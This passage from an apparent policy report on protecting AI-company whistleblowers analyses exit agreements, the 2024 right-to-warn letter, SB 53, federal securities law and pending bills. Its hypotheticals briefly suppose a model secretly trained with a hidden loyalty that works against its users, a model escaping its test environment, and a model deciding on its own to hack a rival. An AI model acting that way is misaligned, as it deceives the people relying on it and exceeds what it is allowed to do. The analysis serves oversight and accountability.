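In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. It hasn't said publicly what the information was, and the information may have had nothing to do with misconduct. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who wrote that California generally protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. If he is right, that protection would not have covered an employee who gave Piper OpenAI's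 exit papers.

Employers can also still use unvested equity to put pressure on employees, who ordinarily lose it when they leave. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the company dismissed him in 2024 shortly before his first equity vested. The equity was worth close to $1 million, and OpenAI offered it to him if he signed the exit documents, according to the account Mowshowitz summarises. He refused. This is only his side of the story, but even under an ordinary contract, a leader can make an engineer who asks awkward questions lose equity by dismissing them before the next vesting date.

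OpenAI's staff also depend on share sales that the company arranges, because it is still private. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that the company now expects to list in 2027. By June 2026, employees had made more than $9 billion from at least eight sales over five years, according to Wilson. OpenAI held another sale in August, worth $7 billion, according to Сарычева's Russian news article *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд*. Outside investors had bought the shares in earlier sales, but this time OpenAI bought them, according to CTech. When OpenAI is the buyer, employees depend on it for the money as well as for permission to sell.

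A stock-market listing removes most of this control. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that current and former staff, and directors other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. These were worth about $28 billion at the closing price of $88.30 two days later. The limit was 10% of the shares the group had agreed not to sell immediately, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), and the rest become available in stages over about a year.

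After that, a former employee can sell on the open market without Anthropic's help, so the company can't punish a critic by leaving them out of a sale. Employees of listed companies also have other protections under federal securities law. But until the restrictions end, an employee with evidence against a leader has a new reason to wait, because publishing it could lower the share price before they can sell.

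OpenAI kept its exit terms out of public view for about five years, although the people who received the papers and the staff who sent them out all knew of them. That group was much larger than the five engineers in the hypothetical. Many of them stood to lose a lot of money, and those who signed had promised not to mention the agreement. An internal complaint would have gone to a company whose most senior executives had signed the papers. OpenAI apologised within a day of Piper's first report and released most of its former staff from the agreement within a week. The press could act quickly because former employees had their own copies of the documents, and any reader could see what was wrong with them. In the hypothetical, the training data altered by the chief executive would be much harder for a reporter to obtain and interpret.

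## What the 2024 "right to warn" letter asked for and what came of it

Less than two weeks after OpenAI released most of its former staff from the ban on criticism, a group of AI company insiders asked for much more in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, including Daniel Kokotajlo, and the other two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Six signatories stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

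The signatories didn't accuse anyone of a particular offence. Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers and wanted to show that the demands weren't aimed only at OpenAI. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the charges thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the *New York Times* that day was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer also noted that the signatories' agreements might have forbidden them to say more. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the signatories were holding back serious evidence or had none.

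### Risks that break no law

The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than anyone else about what their models can do and how well their safeguards work. The companies had financial reasons to avoid oversight and only weak duties to share this knowledge with governments, so employees were among the few people who could hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company. Ordinary whistleblower law didn't solve this because it mainly covers reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

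Jacob Hilton, a signatory who had left OpenAI, gave the example of a company that publicly promises testing in its safety framework but, under commercial pressure, gives its staff too little time to do it. This would not necessarily be illegal, and an employee who noticed would have nobody to tell except the company.

Legislators have since made some of these promises enforceable, but the gap remains. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's models might break out of their test environment and reach Hugging Face, and warned a government body. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee.

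Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, reads the law more broadly. He pointed out that about 45 states, including California, have "public policy" exceptions, which limit an employer's usual freedom to dismiss people. He thought these should cover an AI developer with a valid concern about a catastrophe, even if nobody had broken a law, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024). Sayidali and colleagues describe state law as patchy and say that most states protect only reports of legal violations. A court might agree with Kohn, but an engineer who relied on his view would find out only after losing the job and suing.

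Misuse by leaders falls partly inside this gap. If a law protects only reports of offences, the engineer could be unprotected until the chief executive uses the altered model to commit one, even though a report could do the most good before the model is released.

### What the four principles would let employees say

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, another signatory who had left OpenAI, explained what information each principle covers.

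| What the company would promise | Who could hear the concern | What the employee could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements against risk-related criticism, and no interference with vested equity because of it | Anyone | Public facts and personal opinions |
| A verifiably anonymous reporting process | The board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | Confidential information related to the concern |
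| A culture of open criticism | The same recipients and the public | Confidential information, but no trade secrets or other intellectual property |
| No retaliation for publishing after other routes have failed | The public | Any confidential information related to the concern, but no more than necessary |

All four apply to "risk-related" concerns, which Saunders defines as arguments that a system is causing harm or could cause it. That definition covers a model with a hidden loyalty, but it is a weaker fit for a chief executive who privately uses a sound model to plan a campaign for power, because the danger then comes from the person.

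Under the letter's proposed promise on criticism, a former engineer would be free to call the chief executive untrustworthy but not to reveal the training data, which is roughly the position of OpenAI's former staff today. Several such criticisms of the same executive might still persuade a director to investigate.

Beth Barnes of METR, who had signed OpenAI's secret exit agreement, doubted that such agreements were the main thing keeping people quiet. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, she named three stronger reasons, all of which could remain even if companies abolished every nondisparagement agreement. Confidentiality agreements cover almost anything a person observes at work. Companies also have informal power, and can lose interest in joint research with a critic or make life harder for the critic's colleagues. Finally, researchers want to remain neutral experts.

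This is nevertheless the principle that companies have come closest to adopting. OpenAI had already given up most of its agreements under pressure, and Anthropic later promised that its agreements would not stop people from raising safety concerns. Meta, by contrast, enforced an arbitration clause that barred a former policy director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her critical book about the company. Transformer reported that at a public event in late 2025, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation approached the subject of Facebook.

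In a verifiably anonymous process, employees can check for themselves that their reports are anonymous. Saunders also wanted each concern to go to people inside and outside the company at the same time. In his example of a good system, a report goes to every director, a relevant regulator and a government body with technical expertise. His example of a bad one is a telephone line to a single director who can tell who is calling and may want to keep embarrassing news quiet.

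Simultaneous delivery would help the engineer a lot, because the chief executive couldn't bury a report that a regulator already had. But many chief executives sit on their own boards, as Altman does, so a report about the chief executive that went to every director would also reach the chief executive, who could then start deleting files before the regulator asked for them. A better version would not send the report to anyone it might implicate, and the outside recipient would need the power to order the company to preserve its records.

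Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has built such a system. OpenAI's hotline dates from April 2024, two months before the letter, and the company's own compliance team decides where a report goes next. OpenAI tells staff they may report to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without notifying the company, and it mentions the California Attorney General's hotline for reporting potentially catastrophic safety issues. But the engineer would have to make that second report alone, and the company lists only government bodies as outside authorities. The signatories also wanted the process to be open to former employees, but OpenAI's policy covers them only in the EU, where the law requires it.

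The independent expert organisation is missing too. Saunders hoped for a body credible enough to announce, without revealing details, that it had received several confidential concerns about a company and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly. Anthropic plans something partly similar. It intends to give outside reviewers its risk reports with few redactions and let them publish criticism, including of its conduct during the review. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company. But they start from a document that the chief executive has approved, whereas Saunders's organisation would start from what employees had seen.

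Of the four principles, open criticism could do the most to help employees recognise misuse. An engineer who found a strange dataset could ask colleagues or outside researchers whether they had seen anything similar, without first having to accuse anyone. Several people might then discover that they had each seen part of the same plan. Saunders imagined a company that invited staff every month to write publicly about how their safety work was going, including the failures. He added that the exercise would be worthless if managers quietly reprimanded anyone who wrote something negative.

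Staff have become more willing to speak together. In July 2026, about a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a letter asking the US government for regulation (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). A petition called Pacing the Frontier attracted 394 signatures from OpenAI employees alone, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. In 2024, only four current OpenAI employees signed the right-to-warn letter. But supporting a general policy alongside hundreds of colleagues is much safer than asking what the chief executive's team is doing with a particular dataset.

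Korbak and colleagues, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn, wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the three says he was told the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. Even if OpenAI is right, staff who don't know what they are allowed to share may stop consulting outside experts altogether, including about a leader's conduct.

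### The argument over publishing confidential information

The most contested principle concerned what employees could do when everything else had failed. The signatories accepted that employees should first use a company's anonymous process once it had an adequate one. Until then, employees should remain free to take their concerns to the public. If the process failed, the company should not punish someone for publishing confidential information about a risk. Saunders gave the example of an employee whose company promises a reply within 30 days but sends none, so she talks to a reporter and reveals as little as possible.

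This would allow the engineer to take a report further if the company did not respond, so a chief executive could no longer block it by leaving it unanswered.

Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, called the proposal a serious error in posts that Mowshowitz quotes. He supported some form of whistleblower protection, but thought the letter would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose a frontier developer's confidential information on their own judgment, and that this information could be dangerous in the wrong hands. He also warned that the proposal would destroy trust. He argued that leaders had let employees talk openly about the dangers of AI on the understanding that they kept the company's secrets, and that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to meetings if those staff might later publish what they heard.

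Achiam preferred a narrower request for the freedom to discuss risk without disclosing confidential material. That would have addressed many of the signatories' general worries about AI, but it would be useless for exposing a hidden project, because all the evidence of one is confidential.

The signatories replied to the charge of carte blanche that they had asked for a last resort, to be used only after other steps and without revealing more than necessary. Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, another signatory, said the main aim was to get companies to create a process that people would actually use. A company that faces no consequences for ignoring reports has little reason to build a good process. Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who hadn't signed the letter, also disagreed with Achiam about trust. She said colleagues had sought her views on the ethics of planned launches, even though she might delay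 the launches, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

Askell's experience suggests that honest colleagues may want to hear about a serious problem. Achiam's prediction is more plausible for a leader with something to hide. Such a leader would keep likely objectors off the project even without the letter, but a rule that protects publication would give him another reason to do so.

The worry about employees judging for themselves is harder to answer. Suppose the strange training examples belong to legitimate research on detecting secret loyalties. The compliance team looks into them and tells the engineer, truthfully but without details, that there is no problem. The engineer might decide that the process has failed and go public, which would damage useful research and accuse an innocent person. But a dishonest company would send the same reply, so the engineer can't tell whether the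 process has failed. Someone independent with access to the files would have to decide that.

Mowshowitz sympathised with the signatories but thought this principle went too far. He doubted that any company's promise not to retaliate would be credible, and expected the threat of disclosure to do a lot of damage. He suggested that a company might reasonably dismiss someone who published its secrets, but shouldn't also sue them or get them blacklisted. He thought a person who considered the danger grave enough should publish anyway and accept the consequences. Misuse might then still be exposed, but only if someone willing to give up their career happened to learn of it.

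No major developer appears to have adopted the principle. When it published its revised policy, OpenAI (2026) said that its confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects, and cited the importance of its technology to US national security. The policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct that staff should report. An engineer who took the training data to a journalist could therefore be reported and investigated through the same hotline where the original report had led to no action.

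OpenAI's rules for the EU are more generous because European law requires it. They state that the law may protect someone who goes public after an earlier report did not lead to appropriate action in time. The law may also protect them if they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. That last condition might well apply when a chief executive controls the training records. In this respect, OpenAI's European staff have something close to what the signatories wanted, and in one way better, since they may not have to wait for another route to fail before going public.

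### What adopting the letter in full would leave undone

On the day the letter appeared, OpenAI said it agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and that it was proud of its safety record. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reports that the company also pointed to its hotline and to a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders. OpenAI didn't commit to the letter's principles. A Google spokesman declined to comment to the *New York Times*.

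Suppose the company in the hypothetical had accepted all four of the letter's principles anyway. The fifty or so employees who handle the model's data, computers or tests could criticise the chief executive, report him anonymously and, if nobody acted, publish what they knew. But most of them would still know nothing about the misuse. The signatories wanted employees to be able to share what they had already seen, and didn't ask for a right to inspect restricted projects or read usage logs. Open discussion might help employees combine partial evidence, but only after someone had come across it.

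The principles are also promises made by the people a report might accuse. A chief executive willing to alter a model in secret may be just as willing to find a pretext for dismissing an engineer. He could also try to change the company policy that contains the promises. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy that covers reporting and criticism, though the board must approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Writing the promises into each employee's contract would make them harder to withdraw and give the employee grounds to sue.

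Saunders called the four demands "principles, not laws" and hoped they would influence legislation and company policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against bills with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. But Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). That law protects some of the disclosures the signatories had in mind.

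## What United States law protects

An engineer in the United States who reports a chief executive can't rely on one general law. Congress has never passed a whistleblower statute for AI companies, so protection depends on where the engineer works, whether the company is publicly traded, and what the chief executive has done. A protected disclosure is a report that an employer can't legally punish a worker for making. To qualify, the law must cover the worker, the type of wrongdoing, and the recipient of the report. To be useful, the protection must also offer a remedy large enough to matter to someone whose savings are mostly in company shares.

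### The laws already in force

| Law | Whom it protects | For reporting what | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | A suspected breach of any law | Government and law enforcement; a superior or a colleague able to investigate | Damages, court orders, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| California's SB 53 | "Covered employees" of frontier developers | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a covered colleague able to investigate | Court orders, legal fees and California's general remedies |
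| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees and contractors | A suspected breach of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | Reinstatement, back pay, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Employees of listed companies and of their subsidiaries and contractors | Fraud against shareholders and some other frauds | Federal agencies, Congress or a superior | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, other damages |
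| Dodd-Frank | Employees of listed or private companies | A suspected breach of securities law | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest |

California's general whistleblower law probably matters most, since most of the relevant employees live there (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that what they report is illegal, even if they are wrong. It also protects those who refuse to take part in an illegal act. In court, an employee only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. If the punishment comes within 90 days of the report, it is presumed to be retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise.

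The law has two large gaps. It excludes contractors, and LawAI notes that AI companies often use them for safety work such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). A court might treat a contractor who worked full-time for one company for years as an employee, but this isn't certain. The law also protects only reports of illegal conduct, so it doesn't protect someone who reports a grave danger that breaks no law.

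New York's general law fills both gaps. LawAI observes that it covers a danger of significant harm to even one person. Workers must normally try to tell their employer before going to a public body, unless they reasonably fear that the employer would destroy evidence. That exception would suit someone reporting a chief executive who controls the records. The engineer would have to work in New York for the law to apply.

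New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes transparency duties on frontier developers. Bullock calls these duties substantially identical to California's. The act helps whistleblowers mainly by turning some of a developer's broken promises into breaches of law, which employees and contractors can then report under the general whistleblower statute.

### What changes when a company lists its shares

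Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley in 2002 after the fraud at the energy company Enron, and Dodd-Frank in 2010 after the financial crisis. Sarbanes-Oxley covers the staff of companies listed on a stock market. It has therefore protected Anthropic's engineers since the company listed in November 2026 if they report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress.

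OpenAI is still private, so its engineers would generally have to rely on Dodd-Frank for federal protection against retaliation. In 2018 the Supreme Court decided that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An OpenAI engineer who took evidence of securities fraud to a director and lost their job before contacting the SEC would have no claim under Dodd-Frank, though California's law could still help.

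Employees of a listed company also have more official statements to compare with what they see at work. The company regularly tells investors about its products, controls and risks, and a secret project might make some of those statements materially false. But these laws protect reports of financial wrongdoing, so neither would clearly apply if a chief executive used an internal model to plan a political campaign and nobody misled investors about it.

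Sarbanes-Oxley can also protect some outsiders, because the Supreme Court extended it to employees of a listed company's contractors, as Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment. An outside evaluator of Anthropic's models might therefore have a claim after reporting shareholder fraud, although many evaluators work under unpaid partnerships that may not make them contractors.

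Gitau and colleagues also show that whistleblowers' protection can depend on how a law defines the employers it covers. Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who wrote the Sarbanes-Oxley protection, complained in 2010 that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many failed because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress amended the law that year to include subsidiaries, but too late for people who had already reported misconduct and lost their cases.

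Another federal law protects employees of companies with federal contracts or grants. It covers, among other things, reports that a company has broken a law related to its contract. This law applies to developers that sell their models to federal agencies.

### What SB 53 adds

California's legislators wrote SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly to protect people who report dangers that break no law. This protection applies only to "covered employees," a vague category that LawAI thinks probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety. It may not include the employees who store the training data or run the computers, though in the hypothetical they may be the ones who find the altered examples.

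To report a danger under SB 53, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial and results from a catastrophic risk. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), all the harm must come from a single incident. LawAI points out that a model threatening hundreds of lives through separate channels at different times might not qualify. A would-be whistleblower therefore has to estimate how many people one incident could kill before knowing whether it is safe to speak. A fall in share value doesn't count as property damage, so a hidden alteration that would wipe out the company's market value if it came to light still wouldn't meet the threshold. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower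 Protections*, calls the standard difficult to prove and expects companies to contest its qualifications in court.

A covered employee can ask a court to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and the court must do so if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. The court must also consider whether refusing would frighten other employees into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. An engineer who kept their job this way might keep earning equity, which could be worth more than damages paid years later.

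Luskin criticises SB 53 for not spelling out back pay or compensation. LawAI reads it as building on the remedies already in California's Labor Code, and SB 53's remedies do apply in addition to those of other laws. Luskin and the lawyer Stephen Kohn think the employee could also rely on California's public-policy limits on dismissal, which don't have SB 53's restrictions.

California's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for SB 53's stricter duties, takes in that much in about ten minutes. An employee's lawsuit could cost the company much more, which adds to the deterrent, but the employee has to bring the suit, probably while out of work.

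Neither California law generally protects someone who takes a concern to a private safety organisation or the press. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure even when the danger is imminent. Disclosures to Congress may not be protected either, because SB 53 refers to "a federal authority" without defining it, and a court might decide that the term excludes individual members.

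### The indirect route through a company's promises

Leaders' misuse of AI may violate SB 53 even if it threatens no catastrophe, because the law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. Breaching the framework or making such a statement can bring a fine of up to $1 million. In LawAI's reading, California's general law protects any employee who reports a breach of the framework to the authorities, whether or not they are a covered employee.

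The engineer in the hypothetical would need only reasonable cause to believe that the company had not done what it promised, and wouldn't have to show that the altered model could kill anyone. The framework must describe, for instance, how the company secures the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that determine how the models behave) against unauthorised modification by insiders. Suppose a company has promised that two named teams will approve every change to the weights, and the chief executive's engineers make a change without one team's approval. An employee could report the missing approval without knowing what the change was for.

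This route fails if the company has made no relevant promise, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promise little in their frameworks about misuse by their own leaders. Even the promise about weights may not help. If the chief executive has the power to approve changes, the company can argue that nobody modified the model without authorisation.

Employees have even less to report when a framework is vague. Bullock describes xAI's framework as bare-bones, with only cursory, general descriptions of how the company reduces risk, and thinks California has no realistic way to demand more. A company's leaders can therefore limit what employees may later report by promising very little. But if they weaken an existing promise, SB 53 requires them to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

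A false statement may be easier to report than a breach. If the company publishes a claim that it controls every change to its models, an engineer who knows of an exception can compare it with the claim. SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, so the company might reply that the safety team who wrote the claim didn't know about the exception. That defence would be weaker if the chief executive knew, but the engineer may have no proof of that.

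### An executive orders a secret cyberattack

Suppose the chief executive tells an internal model to break into a rival's servers and copy its research, and an employee finds the commands in the usage log. This is unlikely to count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because a person directed the attack. It might count if the chief executive had only asked for the rival's plans and the model had decided to hack the servers with nobody watching. A court would then have to decide whether there was meaningful human oversight.

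Breaking into someone else's computers is a crime under state and federal law, so even without SB 53, California's general law protects an employee who reports it to the police, the FBI or a manager with authority to investigate. It would also protect an engineer who refused to help. Sarbanes-Oxley separately made it a crime to retaliate against anyone who gives a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. That provision applies whether or not the company is listed, and the maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Gitau and colleagues caution that it wouldn't cover a report to Congress, for example.

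The log might have an innocent explanation, since companies test their models' hacking skills and sometimes attack a system with its owner's permission. An employee who had looked for signs of permission and found none could more easily show reasonable cause. Section 1102.5 would not cover a contractor who monitored the same log in San Francisco, but New York's law would protect a contractor who did so there. An employee who sent the log only to a newspaper would generally not have the protection that calling the FBI would have given them.

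### An executive has a secret loyalty trained into a model

The hidden alteration is a much harder case, because the engineer may not be able to name a law that the chief executive has broken. None of the laws in the table forbids a developer from training a model to favour its chief executive.

Before the model's release, the engineer might argue that the alteration poses a catastrophic risk. A model that secretly works against the ministry using it is arguably evading its user's control, which SB 53 lists among the sources of catastrophic risk. But the engineer would also need to foresee a single incident causing harm above the law's threshold. Slanted summaries and missing documents in several offices are unlikely to qualify, even though together they help defeat a bill.

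SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorised modification of a model's weights, which seems closer to what happened. But the modification must lead to death, injury or the loss of property, and the chief executive would say that he authorised it.

New York's law would let the engineer report a danger without identifying an offence, but the danger must be to public health or safety. Manipulating a legislature doesn't fit that description well. A weakness that the model leaves in a hospital's software would fit better, if the engineer could foresee it from the training data.

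More laws apply once the company sells the model. Selling it to ministries and banks while hiding that it serves someone else's interests could be fraud or a deceptive business practice, depending on what the company told them. An engineer who reasonably believed it was could report it under California's general law. If a federal agency had bought the model, the protection for contractors' employees might also apply. If the company had assured investors that its models contained no hidden goals, the engineer could report the company to the SEC.

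These arguments are plausible, but the engineer would need a lawyer to find them and a court to accept them. They also become available mostly after release, when the loyalty may already be affecting decisions. By contrast, the engineer who found the hacking commands could call the FBI the same day with reasonable confidence.

### The bills before Congress

Senator Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with senators from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report either a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress or a superior. Those who suffered retaliation could get reinstatement,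 double back pay with interest, and compensation. They would first complain to the Labor Department, and if the department hadn't decided within 180 days, they could take the case to federal court and have a jury hear it. Companies could not force them into private arbitration.

The bill would help an engineer who reports the secret loyalty, mainly because it covers dangers to national security. If government departments rely on the model, the engineer could reasonably argue that its hidden loyalties are such a danger, without having to predict a number of deaths. The argument would be weaker for a model sold only to private firms. The bill also covers "AI security vulnerabilities", but this means weaknesses that could let someone acquire advanced AI by theft or similar means, not hidden behaviour.

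Bullock calls the bill the gold standard for federal legislation on AI whistleblowers. It has made little progress on its own. The legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2025) lists its last action as referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. Congress had not enacted the defence bill by early December, and the protections will become law only if the final text includes them.

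That June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a much broader discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its whistleblower section protects only people who report a breach of federal law. Bullock argues that this adds little because state laws, including California's, already protect such reports. Trahan's office signalled that it might be willing to change the section.

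The draft might help the engineer by requiring companies to report critical safety incidents, which include any unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights, even if it harms no one. A company that hid such an incident would be breaking federal law, and an employee who reported that breach would be protected. But as under SB 53, the chief executive could reply that he had authorised the change. The draft keeps California's thresholds for catastrophic risk but drops the requirement that all the harm come from a single incident.

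In exchange, the draft would suspend state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". California's general whistleblower law would probably survive, because the draft exempts laws that apply to every industry. But if the draft suspended SB 53's protections and the federal section stayed as written, safety staff in California could lose their right to report a catastrophic risk that broke no law.

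The sponsors turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act and introduced it on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan later revised the bill, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reported in December that the new version would not override stronger state laws. None of these proposals had become law by 5 December 2026. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and a member would have to introduce it again.

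### What critics would change

Gitau and colleagues support Grassley's bill but want to remove its reference to a failure to respond appropriately. The current wording would require an employee to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. No comparable federal law requires this, and an employer could cite even a cosmetic response as a defence. In the hypothetical, the chief executive could order a short review of the strange training examples, have a loyal subordinate declare them harmless, and then argue that the engineer had no protection.

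The proposed amendments would also protect people who report breaches of state AI laws. Without that change, an engineer who reported that the company had lied about its safety framework in violation of SB 53 would have to rely on California law for protection, because the lie might not break any federal law. Another change would protect people who refuse to carry out an order they reasonably believe is illegal, or who help a colleague make a report. Protecting those who help could matter in a compartmentalised project, where two people may have to combine what they know before either has a case.

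Outside evaluators would gain protection if they had access to a non-public system under a written agreement, whether or not the developer paid them. Sayidali and colleagues warn that a company can now use its terms of service to cut off access for a tester who finds something inconvenient.

Gitau and colleagues would also have the bill state explicitly that back pay includes equity, because the bill doesn't say and court decisions on the question are unsettled. They cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. If half is equity and a court counts only salary, double back pay for a year out of work comes to about $557,000, no more than the engineer would have earned by staying. That amount wouldn't cover any growth in the value of the lost shares.

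They also propose a fine of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each act of retaliation. A company with annual revenue of $5 billion could be fined up to $50 million, which is 5,000 times California's maximum penalty. Individuals who deliberately retaliate could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the employee had reported a substantial danger to the public. The threat of prison would probably deter a chief executive more than a fine that shareholders pay.

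Some proposals aim to help whistleblowers before they lose anything. One would forbid companies from imposing agreements that discourage protected reports, as the SEC's rule already does for securities law. Another would let courts protect an employee's job while a case continues. Employees on work visas may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs, so the government could grant them permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while a complaint is pending.

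Gitau and colleagues' most contentious proposal is to protect some disclosures to the public, under conditions much like those in European law, such as when earlier reports have failed or the danger is imminent. The protection would not cover classified information. They acknowledge that letting employees go directly to the public would be unprecedented in the United States.

AI companies object that disclosures could expose trade secrets. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* accepts that this concern is legitimate but concludes that Grassley's bill addresses it, while protecting more people and more kinds of report than SB 53. The conclusion on trade secrets seems fair for the bill as introduced, since it covers disclosures only to government and to people inside the company. Protecting disclosures to the press would be harder to reconcile with trade secrecy, because a published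 secret can't be made secret again if the employee turns out to be wrong.

Industry groups also opposed the Great American AI Act draft, as did civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The draft was 269 pages long and covered subjects from schools to cybersecurity, so their opposition doesn't show that they reject protection for whistleblowers. Employers could reasonably worry about some of the proposed fixes. If Congress copied California's 90-day presumption, for example, an employee who expected to be fired for poor work could file a report first, and the company would then have to prove its reasons. The company could still win with good records of the poor work, and the presumption would most help an engineer whose chief executive had invented the reasons afterwards.

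## Where a report can go outside the company

Even if the law protects an engineer who reports the chief executive, the report achieves little unless it reaches a capable recipient outside the company, such as a regulator, legislator, journalist or independent body. The recipient has to understand why some odd training examples matter, get access to the model and its records to verify the suspicion, and compel the company to change something, and few can do all three.

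| Recipient | Can they understand the report? | Can they verify it? | Can they compel a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | With new AI staff or outside help | Can investigate and demand records | Yes, if the company broke a law |
| SEC | Better on finance than on AI training | Can demand records and testimony | Yes, for breaches of securities law |
| FBI and federal prosecutors | Better on hacking and fraud than on AI training | Can get search warrants | Yes, by prosecuting crimes |
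| Congress | With expert staff and witnesses | A committee can issue subpoenas, but a lone member can only ask | By passing a law, or indirectly through publicity |
| EU AI Office | Yes, AI is its speciality | Can demand documents and test models | Yes, for breaches of the EU AI Act |
| Journalists | With expert help | Only from what sources provide | No, except through publicity |
| Independent evaluators | Yes | Only with the access the company allows | No |

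### Recipients in the United States

California's Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline and refers callers to the appropriate authority. SB 53 lets certain employees report a catastrophic risk even when no law has been broken, but LawAI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene then. The hidden alteration could be such a case until the company sells the model to someone it has deceived. Developers send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. SB 53 also doesn't require either office to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential.

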